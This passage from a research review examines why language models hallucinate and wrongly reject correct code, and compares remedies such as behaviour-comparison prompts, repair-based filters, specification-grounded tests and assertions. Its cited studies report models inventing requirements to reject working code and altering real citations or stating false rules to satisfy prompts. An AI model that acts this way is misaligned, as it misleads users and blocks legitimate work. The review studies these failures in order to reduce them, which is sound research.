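Larger models do somewhat better. According to Moon, the four frontier models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

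None of this refutes the incentive argument, because a model trained under binary scoring has had little reason to learn what a stated penalty means. A better test would train copies of one model under different penalties. Moon cites a study by Mohamadi and colleagues that comes close. In that study, a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded weakly, but models trained for one penalty each did well when the penalty was high. This suggests that models can learn from a penalty in training even if they mostly ignore one in a prompt.

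### From guessing to false rejection

Jin and Chen's reviewers had to answer "yes" or "no", so they couldn't abstain. A reviewer in that position has to weigh the two possible errors against each other. Let q be the probability that the code is faulty, F the cost of accepting faulty code and R the cost of rejecting correct code. Accepting has an expected cost of qF and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − q)R, so rejecting is better when:

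q > R / (R + F)

If missing a fault and rejecting correct code are equally harmful, the reviewer should reject code that is more likely than not to be faulty. If missing a fault is nine times as harmful, the reviewer should reject any code with more than a 10 percent chance of a fault, including code with an estimated 85 percent chance of being correct.

Training that punished missed bugs much more heavily than false alarms could therefore make a model strict without making it worse at judging code. Whether post-training does this is conjecture, and we can't tell from the false rejection rates. Several of Jin and Chen's models also made false claims about the code, which a cautious threshold doesn't explain.

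### Other proposed causes

**Learned predictions about bugs.** People probably write more about code that fails than about code that works, so a model may learn to predict certain faults. It would then report a missing check because such reports often follow similar code. This is conjecture, but some cases are suggestive. For example, Gemini's false prediction of "Time Limit Exceeded" is consistent with training on many programming-contest results.

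Kalai and colleagues mention a similar problem with questions that differ from those in the training data. They suggest that some models may answer "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" incorrectly. Researchers could test the idea properly for code by training two otherwise identical models, one on text that mentions a particular bug more often, and comparing how often each reports that bug in correct code.

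**Requests that presuppose a fault.** Experimental evidence indicates that the wording of a request can shift verdicts in either direction, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Asking for a repair made several of the models in Jin and Chen's study stricter. In the test that Shah describes, most models missed more vulnerabilities when told that the code was free of bugs.

Asking for a repair may make a model more likely to answer "no" by implying that something is wrong. But in Jin and Chen's prompt, "no" was also the only verdict that required further work, and a model trained to give full responses might favour it for that reason. A prompt that required equally detailed work after a "yes" would help to separate these explanations.

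**Later steps can build on an early error.** Researchers call this snowballing, and it has better experimental support. In the graph-colouring study, a single invented edge could make the answer wrong even though every later step was valid. When Abdollahi and colleagues corrected a model's faulty calculation, that alone was often enough to give the right output, so in those cases the wrong output did depend on the earlier mistake. The harm that outdated notes did in Mouseli and Moayedi's locked-file test also suggests snowballing.

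Later steps don't always depend on earlier ones, though. Hu and colleagues describe experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues on artificial tasks, in which models reached correct answers from invalid reasoning traces. Training the models on corrupted traces also did little harm. So a false sentence in a trace may have caused a wrong verdict, but finding one doesn't prove that it did.

**Rewards for final answers alone.** Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can build binary scoring into training. If a program checks only the final answer, a reasoning trace with a false claim still earns the full reward when it reaches the correct answer, and an honest "I can't tell" earns nothing.

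There is evidence for part of this account. A survey by Hu and colleagues cites several studies, including one by Song and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain, even when a question has no answer. The proposed mechanism is less certain. Li and Ng argue that rewarding a model only at the end makes the training signal noisy and keeps the model's predictions widely spread while it explores, which pushes it towards wrong answers. Other studies in the survey find that reinforcement learning narrows a model's range of answers, and it isn't obvious how to reconcile this with Li and Ng's argument.

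### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Hu and colleagues conclude that growing evidence suggests reasoning models hallucinate more, but that researchers still disagree about models that have gone through the full training process.

Yao and colleagues found that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it. Li and Ng, however, found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after supervised training. The survey also cites evidence that letting a model reason for longer does not reliably make its factual claims more accurate.

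Treating reasoning models as one group may not be useful. Both OpenAI models in the SimpleQA comparison are reasoning models, yet one answered 26 percent of the questions incorrectly and the other 75 percent. Most of that gap comes from how often they declined to answer, which depends on more than whether a model writes a reasoning trace.

Whether more reasoning helps also depends on the question. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counts such letters by spelling out the word and checking each one. Spelling out the word helps because the model receives it as a few multi-letter tokens, which make the individual letters hard to identify. The same approach could not supply a fact the model had never learned, such as a person's birthday.

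### Obeying a constraint and stating facts

*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) compares the same models with more and less reasoning, and shows how these effects can combine. Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, without web search, to recommend ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The task was deliberately awkward because much of the best-known work in these areas appeared at conferences rather than in journals.

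The study compared no reasoning with medium effort for GPT-5.2. Users can't turn Gemini's reasoning off completely, so the study compared minimal with high effort for that model. Each condition produced 250 records, and twenty students looked up the papers on Google Scholar.

| Type of record | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini, minimal | Gemini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, presented as a conference paper or preprint | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
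| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other three. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the paper gives the share of invented papers as 8.8 percent in one place, but its count of 20 out of 250 is 8.0 percent.

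With reasoning, both models met the constraint far more often, but they also changed the citation details of more real papers to fit it. In one example, a model cited a real NeurIPS conference paper as an IEEE journal article and made up the issue and page numbers. Invented papers also became more common, although only Gemini's increase was statistically significant.

Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace honest violations with distortions that are harder to detect. This happened in some records, but most of the improvement seems genuine. For GPT-5.2, violations fell by 61.6 percentage points, while altered and invented papers together rose by only 8.8. The rest of the drop was matched by a rise in records with none of these three faults, which are presumably real journal articles, though some may have minor errors. For Gemini, violations fell by 40 points, while altered and invented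 papers together rose by 12.

With reasoning, the share of records with fully accurate details, whether or not the paper was a journal article, rose from 56.0 to 66.4 percent for GPT-5.2 but fell from 63.2 to 49.2 percent for Gemini. So the experiment doesn't support a general claim that reasoning makes models less truthful.

The prompt also made it hard for models to admit gaps, because it required ten records with every field filled in and no explanation. A model that could identify only six suitable articles couldn't say so, and could express doubt only through a confidence figure for each record. Niimi recommends giving models an acceptable alternative when they can't meet a request. The study did not examine the reasoning traces, so it can't show whether the models detected that they were altering the facts.

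Even without a special reasoning mode, models can satisfy a constraint but get the facts wrong. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four older models to support 144 claims with references. When the prompt also required papers from a set range of years, the share of references that the researchers could match to a real paper fell from 38.1 to 11.9 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5 to 1.9 percent for GPT-4o. At most 2.6 percent of any model's references fell outside that range.

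The date ranges all ended in 2025, when the models' knowledge was weakest, so some of the fall is probably due to missing knowledge. But the models still produced references with acceptable dates. A year is easy to change, which may be why even GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, obeyed this constraint so well. Turning a conference paper into a journal article requires more changes, and reasoning may make those easier.

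These models became more faithful to their instructions but less accurate about the world. A code reviewer faces a similar pressure when told to find three problems in code that has only one.

### Can models correct themselves?

Unaided self-correction, in which a model revises its own output without test results, a solver or a search engine, worked poorly in early experiments. In the graph-colouring experiments of 2023, GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 problems when it answered once, but only 1 when it criticised and revised its own work.

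Developers have since trained models to check their work as they reason, and the evidence is now more mixed. Hu and colleagues report that some researchers think this reflection prevents reasoning from collapsing, while others find it superficial. Kang and colleagues partly reconcile these views. They found that reflection rarely changed a model's final answer, but training on traces that included reflection made the model's first attempt more likely to be right. The benefit may therefore come mostly from learning to reason better the first time.

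The survey also reports that researchers can detect signs in a model's internal activity of whether its answer is correct, but models don't reliably use this information to stop when they are right. Some models even discard a correct answer the user gave them and start again.

Self-checking works better when a model uses it only to decide whether to abstain. In the *Nature* study, Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answer the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers for every model without any outside information.

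The method also reduced the number of right answers, because a model sometimes gets a question right once and wrong the next time. It withholds doubtful answers but doesn't correct them. The incentive problem applies here too, since a developer who cared only about a binary benchmark would have a reason not to use a method that lowers accuracy.

The results described earlier for code are similarly modest. When GPT-5.2 revised its own reviews, it became more thorough but noisier. Some models approved most of their own faulty Python conversions, while others approved none. Current models can detect some of their own mistakes, but self-checking is not a dependable substitute for running the code.

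### Why more reasoning can help and still raise false rejections

A reviewer can use extra reasoning to think of more objections or to test the ones it already has. These two uses have opposite effects when the code is correct.

Suppose each objection a reviewer considers has a 3 percent chance of wrongly convincing it that correct code is faulty, and that these chances are independent. If it considers k objections, the probability of a false rejection is:

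1 − 0.97^k

With 5 objections the false rejection rate is about 14 percent, and with 20 it is about 46 percent. The reviewer would probably also find more real faults, so it would do better on faulty code. If it then tested each objection and discarded four fifths of the mistaken ones, the chance per objection would fall from 3 percent to 0.6 percent. The false rejection rate with 20 objections would then be about 11 percent, lower than with 5 untested ones.

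These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how reasoning could make a model better at solving problems yet worse at recognizing correct code. The outcome depends on whether the model checks its objections against the specification and stops reasoning at the right point.

Models are known to have trouble ending their reasoning. Hu and colleagues describe many studies in which accuracy first rises with the length of a trace and then falls. Wrong answers also tend to have longer traces than right ones, although this could partly be because hard questions lead to both longer traces and more errors. Models often reason at length about simple problems and continue after reaching the answer. When a question lacks necessary information, they may identify the gap early but then keep speculating about what the user meant. A one-sentence description of a short, correct function could cause both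 problems.

Jin and Chen's results don't test this account directly, because their full prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation. That prompt called for more writing after a rejection, which isn't the same as more reasoning before a decision. To test the account directly, researchers could give one model the same functions under a neutral prompt and a fault-finding prompt, and vary how long it reasons before its verdict. If fault-finding is the problem, longer reasoning should raise false rejections mainly under the fault-finding prompt.

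## What reduces these failures?

A model that wrongly rejects code is relying on its own reading of the requirement and of what the code does. Remedies either make the model state both more carefully or give it outside evidence, such as a test result or an answer from the user.

### Prompts that compare before judging

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Jin and Chen (2025) tried two prompts that put the analysis before the verdict and don't ask for a repair.

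In the obligation audit, the model first lists what the requirement obliges the code to do, including inputs, outputs, edge cases and constraints. It then marks each obligation as satisfied or not, and decides whether the code fulfils all the "essential" ones.

In the behaviour comparison, the model summarises what the program should do, separately describes what the code does, then compares the two point by point.

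For the mean function, a good audit would list only one obligation, to return the mean of a non-empty list of numbers, so the code couldn't fail for lacking a type check. Both prompts could reduce added requirements and drift because the model writes down its standard before judging.

The table shows the percentage of correct programs each model accepted on HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, in that order.

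| Model | Short prompt | Obligation audit | Behaviour comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 / 63.7 / 62.5 | 72.0 / 48.3 / 70.0 | 85.4 / 68.9 / 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1 / 66.5 / 72.5 | 67.7 / 69.1 / 82.5 | 73.8 / 62.5 / 85.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0 / 56.9 / 80.0 | 82.9 / 66.1 / 77.5 | 78.0 / 62.7 / 82.5 |

In Jin and Chen's results, each prompt helped in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, although they write that both do markedly better across all of them. The audit made GPT-4o considerably worse on MBPP, where its acceptance of correct code fell by 15.4 points.

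Jin and Chen don't discuss that drop. One possible explanation is that MBPP's short descriptions may not mention the edge cases and constraints that the model must look for in the audit. A model that finds none may invent some and then reject the code for not meeting them.

The results show that a longer prompt doesn't necessarily make a model stricter. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 11.0 percent of correct programs with the full prompt and 85.4 percent with the behaviour comparison, although both require much more writing than a yes or no answer. The comparison leaves out the repair, delays the verdict and uses more neutral wording, so the study can't show which of these changes mattered.

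A bigger limitation is that the 2025 study gave the models only correct code, so a prompt that just made them more lenient would look like an improvement. Suppose GPT-4o accepted 2.4 percent of faulty HumanEval functions with the short prompt, as it did in the 2026 study. If the behaviour comparison only made it more lenient, and no better at telling correct code from faulty code, the d′ formula used earlier implies that it would accept about 16 percent of the faulty functions.

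### Running the code and its repair

Jin and Chen's 2026 remedy checks a model's rejection of a function against the repair that the full prompt asks for. If the repaired function behaves exactly like the original, the original probably didn't need repairing.

Their Fix-guided Verification Filter applies whenever a model answers "no" and supplies a repair. GPT-4o writes extra tests from the task description, whichever model did the review. The filter then runs the original and the repair on these tests and on the benchmark's own tests, which leads to one of four outcomes:

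| Original | Repair | What the filter does | Example with the mean function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the code | The repair only adds a type check |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the code | The repair replaces `/` with `//` |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection | The original used `//`, and the repair uses `/` |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests and has the model judge again, up to twice, before keeping the rejection | An extra test wrongly expects 0 for an empty list, and both versions raise an error |

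The filter greatly reduced false rejections. This table gives averages across the five models. The short prompt's averages, included for comparison, are calculated from the main results.

| Benchmark | Short prompt | Full prompt | Full prompt with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 34.2% | 54.8% | 16.3% |
| MBPP | 52.9% | 69.0% | 28.9% |
| QuixBugs | 38.5% | 51.0% | 24.0% |

Part of the improvement only undoes the harm from the full prompt. On MBPP, GPT-4o falsely rejected 40.0 percent of correct programs with the filter, compared with 35.9 percent with the short prompt. In the other 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the filter did better than the short prompt.

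False acceptance rose slightly in most cases, including by 2.5 points on QuixBugs for four of the five models. Jin and Chen attribute this to shallow tests that some faulty programs pass. Gemini's false acceptance fell on HumanEval and MBPP, which is odd because the filter only reconsiders rejections and so can't reduce acceptances. The figures before and after filtering may therefore come from different runs. If so, ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the other changes.

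The more serious problem is that the filter has access to the benchmark's own tests. The reference solutions should pass these tests, so anyone who has them could accept whatever passes, without the model's review. That rule would falsely reject almost none of the reference solutions, while the filter still rejects 16 to 29 percent of them. Jin and Chen compare the filter only with the unfiltered prompt, so their results don't show what the model's review adds to running the tests.

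Jin and Chen originally asked how well models judge code without tests. A reviewer who had no tests would have to rely on the ones GPT-4o wrote, and Jin and Chen don't report how the filter performs with those alone. The method also takes more work than a prompt, since it requires a repair, a set of new tests and running two programs, and it never examines faulty code that the model has accepted.

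### Tests written from the specification

If no tests exist, someone has to write them and give each one an expected result. A model that guesses that result can add a requirement in a test as easily as in a review.

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) examined how much it helps to give the test-writer a full specification. A model first wrote a function from a short request, called a ticket. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always wrote the tests without seeing the code, then repaired the code if any test failed. Haeri and Ghelichi used a hidden set of hand-written tests to determine whether the final version was correct.

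The tickets left out some of the specification's requirements. One ticket described a function that restricts a number to a range between `lo` and `hi`, but not what should happen if `lo` is larger than `hi`. The specification required the function to raise an error in that case. A typical draft was `max(lo, min(x, hi))`, which returns 10 instead of raising an error when `x` is 5, `lo` is 10 and `hi` is 0.

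Haeri and Ghelichi varied what the test-writer received to separate the effect of the specification's content from the effect of the number of tests. K is the number of rules in the task's specification, usually four or five.

| Given to the test-writer | Tests | Faulty drafts caught, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket only | K | 0 |
| Ticket only | 2K | 3 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to break the task into K behaviours first | K | 2 |
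| Ticket, with an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases | K | 18 |
| Ticket and specification, as a paragraph | K | 27 |
| Ticket and specification, as K rules with one test each | K | 30 |

Neither doubling the number of tests nor planning them in advance helped much. Supplying the specification helped a great deal, even when it was written as an ordinary paragraph. Splitting it into rules added only the last three detections, all on a task about dividing a sum of money. In those cases, the test-writer knew the rule but hadn't written a test that triggered the fault.

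After repair, all the programs were correct when the tests came from the rules, compared with 62 percent when the test-writer had only the ticket and an instruction to cover edge cases. The gap was 38 percentage points for code by each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, even though the ticket-only programs had two rounds of repair and the others had one. The gap was 28 points when GPT-5.3-codex did every job in the process, and 19 points when Gemini 3.5 Flash did.

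Unsurprisingly, a test-writer who knows the rules tests for them. Haeri and Ghelichi reply that the hidden tests cover more than the rules, and that the paper's contribution is to measure the size of the benefit. That is reasonable, but the "faults" are mostly departures from a specification that the model writing the code wasn't given in any of the main conditions. Giving it the rules would be the obvious first thing to try.

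The results on false alarms are closer to the problem in code review. On three further functions, tests written without the specification failed correct code in 33 percent of checks, while tests written from it never did. One of these functions converts a positive integer to a spreadsheet column name. Without the specification, the test-writer tested 0 on all three attempts and assumed the function should raise an error. The specification doesn't cover 0, and the reference solution returns an empty string, so these tests added a requirement.

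The paper's own checks make the benefit look less general. In a rerun through a different interface, the same Sonnet 4.6 test-writer caught all 30 faulty drafts with only the ticket and the edge-case instruction, up from 18. Haeri and Ghelichi don't explain the increase. Opus 4.8 still caught only half without the rules in that rerun, so the specification can matter a lot, but how much seems to depend on the set-up as well as the model.

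The other check used 24 HumanEval problems, whose descriptions are much more complete. Five models produced only 22 faulty programs in 360 attempts. Tests based on rules caught 13 of these, and tests written without rules caught 14. For the Claude models, both kinds of test wrongly rejected 38 of 202 correct programs, or about 19 percent. Writing tests from a specification therefore didn't reduce false rejections on the benchmark that Jin and Chen used, probably because the specification added little to the problem descriptions.

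### Incomplete and wrong specifications

Tests based on a specification inherit its mistakes. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input from five tasks, the number of faulty drafts caught fell from 30 to 6, even though the remaining tests were all accurate. Haeri and Ghelichi say this failure isn't silent, but a team that didn't know a rule was missing wouldn't notice it, because all its tests would pass.

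They also added a wrong rule that matched the fault, such as "return an empty list" where the correct rule required an error. The tests still caught all 30 faulty drafts, but 15 of the 87 tests now checked for the wrong result. Because the correct rule was still in the list, this experiment tested a specification that contradicts itself. If the wrong rule had replaced the correct one, the fault would have passed tests that accurately followed the specification.

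Models can draft the rules, but they have trouble with those for error and boundary conditions, which are the ones that matter here. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote rules from the tickets alone, tests based on them caught 47 percent of the faulty drafts and failed no correct ones. When the prompt also asked for error and boundary conditions, the tests caught every faulty draft but failed a third of the correct ones. One rule the model invented required a Roman numeral converter to reject lower-case letters.

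The main difficulty with this method is knowing enough to write correct rules. Computing cost only an estimated $6.84 per thousand tasks, compared with $5.83 for tests without the rules. A person would have had to add or correct only five rules across the eight main tasks, but would have had to know what each function should do in unusual cases.

A reviewer that lacks such a rule may supply its own. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, took a function that calculates reserve fuel for aircraft and deliberately swapped the required times for jet and piston engines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the function five times without a specification. Each time, it stated the swapped values as the official international rule and approved the code. Gemini caught the error every time.

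Zietsman tested only a few functions and wrote the specification's tests to target faults already planted in those functions, so the tests' perfect score means little. An accident in an earlier experiment is more informative. The descriptions inside the code initially stated the industry conventions that the code broke, which gave the reviewer a specification to check it against. Zietsman had to replace these descriptions with neutral ones to test review without a specification.

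There is also some evidence from practice. Zietsman reports that Wang and colleagues (2025), in a different study from the one on contracts, based an industrial review tool on specifications written by people. Developers adopted its suggestions 90.9 percent more often than those of an ordinary model reviewer. This suggests that the tool's comments were more useful, but it doesn't show that the tool found more faults.

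### Correcting a model's reading of the task

A complete specification doesn't help if the model misreads it. Tian and Chen (2026), in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, describe a method called Specine that tries to find out how a model understood a task from the code it wrote:

1. One agent writes code from the specification, and another writes tests from the same specification without seeing the code.
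2. If the code fails any test, a third agent looks only at the code and describes the task it appears to solve, including its purpose, inputs and outputs.
3. A fourth agent compares this description with the original specification and adds clarifications where they differ. It chooses from ten kinds, such as key concepts, output format and worked examples.
4. The first agent writes new code. Specine keeps the clarifications if more tests pass, and repeats the process up to ten times.

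In one programming-contest problem, GPT-4o-mini misunderstood the two types of query its program had to answer. Specine added an explanation of what the queries were for, and the next program was correct.

On APPS, a set of contest problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 33.7 percent in a single attempt, 49.0 percent with the best competing method and 56.3 percent with Specine. All four models in the study, which were small or older, did better with Specine than with any of the ten alternatives on every benchmark. Specine used about 24 times as many tokens as a single attempt with GPT-4o-mini, but fewer than the other methods that use several agents.

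Specine addresses misread specifications, and possibly drift, because it compares what the code does with the original request. But a test can also fail when the model understood the request and made a mistake in the code, so a failed test doesn't prove that the model misread anything.

The clarifications can also add requirements. One of the ten kinds defines what should happen with invalid input, and another adds edge cases the model makes up. Contest problems usually guarantee valid input, so an unnecessary check would rarely lower a program's score. In ordinary software, the same clarification could change what the user asked for. An external record like ProjectGuard's, which leaves out suggestions the user hasn't accepted, would guard against this.

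### Demanding evidence for each objection

Jin and Chen suggest that a reviewer should have to quote the requirement that the code violates and give a concrete input that shows the violation. They also recommend separating a "possible risk" from a "confirmed violation". They don't test either idea, but it's easy to see how the demand for evidence would work on the mean function:

| Objection | Requirement it can quote | Input that shows a violation |
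|---|---|---|
| The code lacks a type check | None | None that the specification permits |
| The code crashes on an empty list | None, and the word "non-empty" rules the case out | None that the specification permits |
| The code uses `//` and rounds down | "Return the mean" | For 2 and 3, it returns 2 instead of 2.5 |

The earlier studies suggest that a reviewer would need to provide both a quotation and an input that demonstrates the problem. DeepSeek-R1's accurate quotations didn't always support its conclusions, and GPT-5.4 backed some false bug reports with demonstrations that relied on untrue assumptions about the program. Someone still has to check that the quotation supports the objection and that the specification permits the input.

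The expected result needs checking too. The test that called the column-name function with 0 had an input and a clear expected result, but the model had invented that result.

The rule would also suppress some correct objections, because GPT-5.4 couldn't demonstrate every real fault. A reviewer could report the undemonstrated faults as possible risks without rejecting the code. The rule doesn't help with faults that the reviewer never notices.

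A model can also write its reasoning about code in a form that a computer can check. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) trained models to insert assertions, which are conditions that must be true when the program reaches a certain line. For example, a program that merges overlapping intervals may need to sort them by their starting points first. The sentence "the intervals should be sorted" is too vague for a computer to check, so the assertion specifies that no interval may start before the previous one. If a faulty program sorts by end points, it will put 10–20 before 1–100, and the assertion will fail.

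For training, the researchers kept only assertions that held in every test of a correct program and exposed at least 90 percent of the relevant faults they had inserted. They then compared four ways of judging whether a contest solution was correct, scoring each by its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth and 1 when they are all correct.

| Model | Direct verdict | Chain of thought | Program states described in words | Assertions |
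|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.236 | 0.211 | 0.310 | 0.307 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.283 | 0.229 | 0.366 | 0.384 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.394 | 0.248 | 0.455 | 0.493 |

Ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning made all three models worse. Describing the program's state in words at each stage helped about as much as assertions did, but took roughly 45 to 52 times as many tokens.

These scores call for some caution because, in the same results, the shares of correct programs accepted and rejected add up to 50 percent instead of 100. This inconsistency makes it unclear whether assertions reduced false rejections, false acceptances or both.

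Assertions can also be wrong. Even after training, the largest model's assertions had an average correctness score of 0.81 on correct programs, where 1 would mean that they always held. A false assertion is another way for a model to add a requirement, but a developer can see exactly what the requirement is and run the assertion. This method mainly addresses vague claims about logic and errors in simulating execution. It requires training and a way to run the code.

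### Asking the user

Testing can't reveal what the user wants when the specification leaves it open. If the specification for the mean function doesn't mention empty lists, a reviewer can ask "Should an empty list return zero or raise an error?" instead of choosing an answer and judging the code by it. Asking addresses underspecification and the added requirements that result from it.

Asking has a cost, because it interrupts someone. As before, q is the chance that the code is faulty (here, that it isn't what the user wanted), and F and R are the costs of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting it. If a question costs C and the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when:

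C < min(qF, (1 − q)R)

The right-hand side is the expected loss from the better guess. If either mistake wastes ten minutes and asking takes two, the reviewer should ask whenever q is between 20 and 80 percent.

An overconfident reviewer will ask too rarely. If it estimates a 5 percent chance of a fault, it expects to lose only half a minute on average by accepting the code, so it doesn't ask. If the real chance is 30 percent, the expected loss is three minutes and it should have asked.

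Haeri and Ghelichi's results suggest that a few well-chosen questions could prevent many of these failures, since a person had to add or correct only five rules across eight tasks. But a model may have difficulty finding those questions, because it can't ask about a gap it doesn't notice. When Sonnet 4.6 drafted rules for the function that restricts a number to a range, it wrote one for the case where `lo` equals `hi` but none for the case where `lo` is larger than `hi`.

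A user may find it easier to judge a test than to answer an open question. Haeri and Ghelichi mention TiCoder, an earlier system that uses tests to clarify what a user wants, with the user's involvement. A user may not think to mention empty lists but can quickly say whether an example looks right.

### Training for confidence and abstention

Training can make a model's confidence more useful for deciding when to ask or abstain. Hathidara's reward based on the Brier score made an agent's stated confidence a much better predictor of success, and work by Mohamadi and colleagues suggests that penalising wrong answers during training can teach models to abstain. Hathidara's agent wasn't reviewing code, so it's uncertain how well the result would carry over to that task.

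This training addresses overconfidence. It needs many attempts with known outcomes, and a model that learns to abstain will also withhold some correct answers. The training doesn't directly prevent a model from adding requirements or drifting from the specification, which can happen even when the model is well calibrated.

A developer can also get a confidence score from tests instead of the model's self-assessment. Haeri and Ghelichi ranked draft programs by the share of tests they passed. With tests based on the specification, almost none of the top third of drafts were faulty. With tests based only on the ticket, and no instruction to cover edge cases, even the highest-ranked drafts were often wrong. A team could automatically accept the top third from the specification-based ranking, but a person would still have to check the rest.
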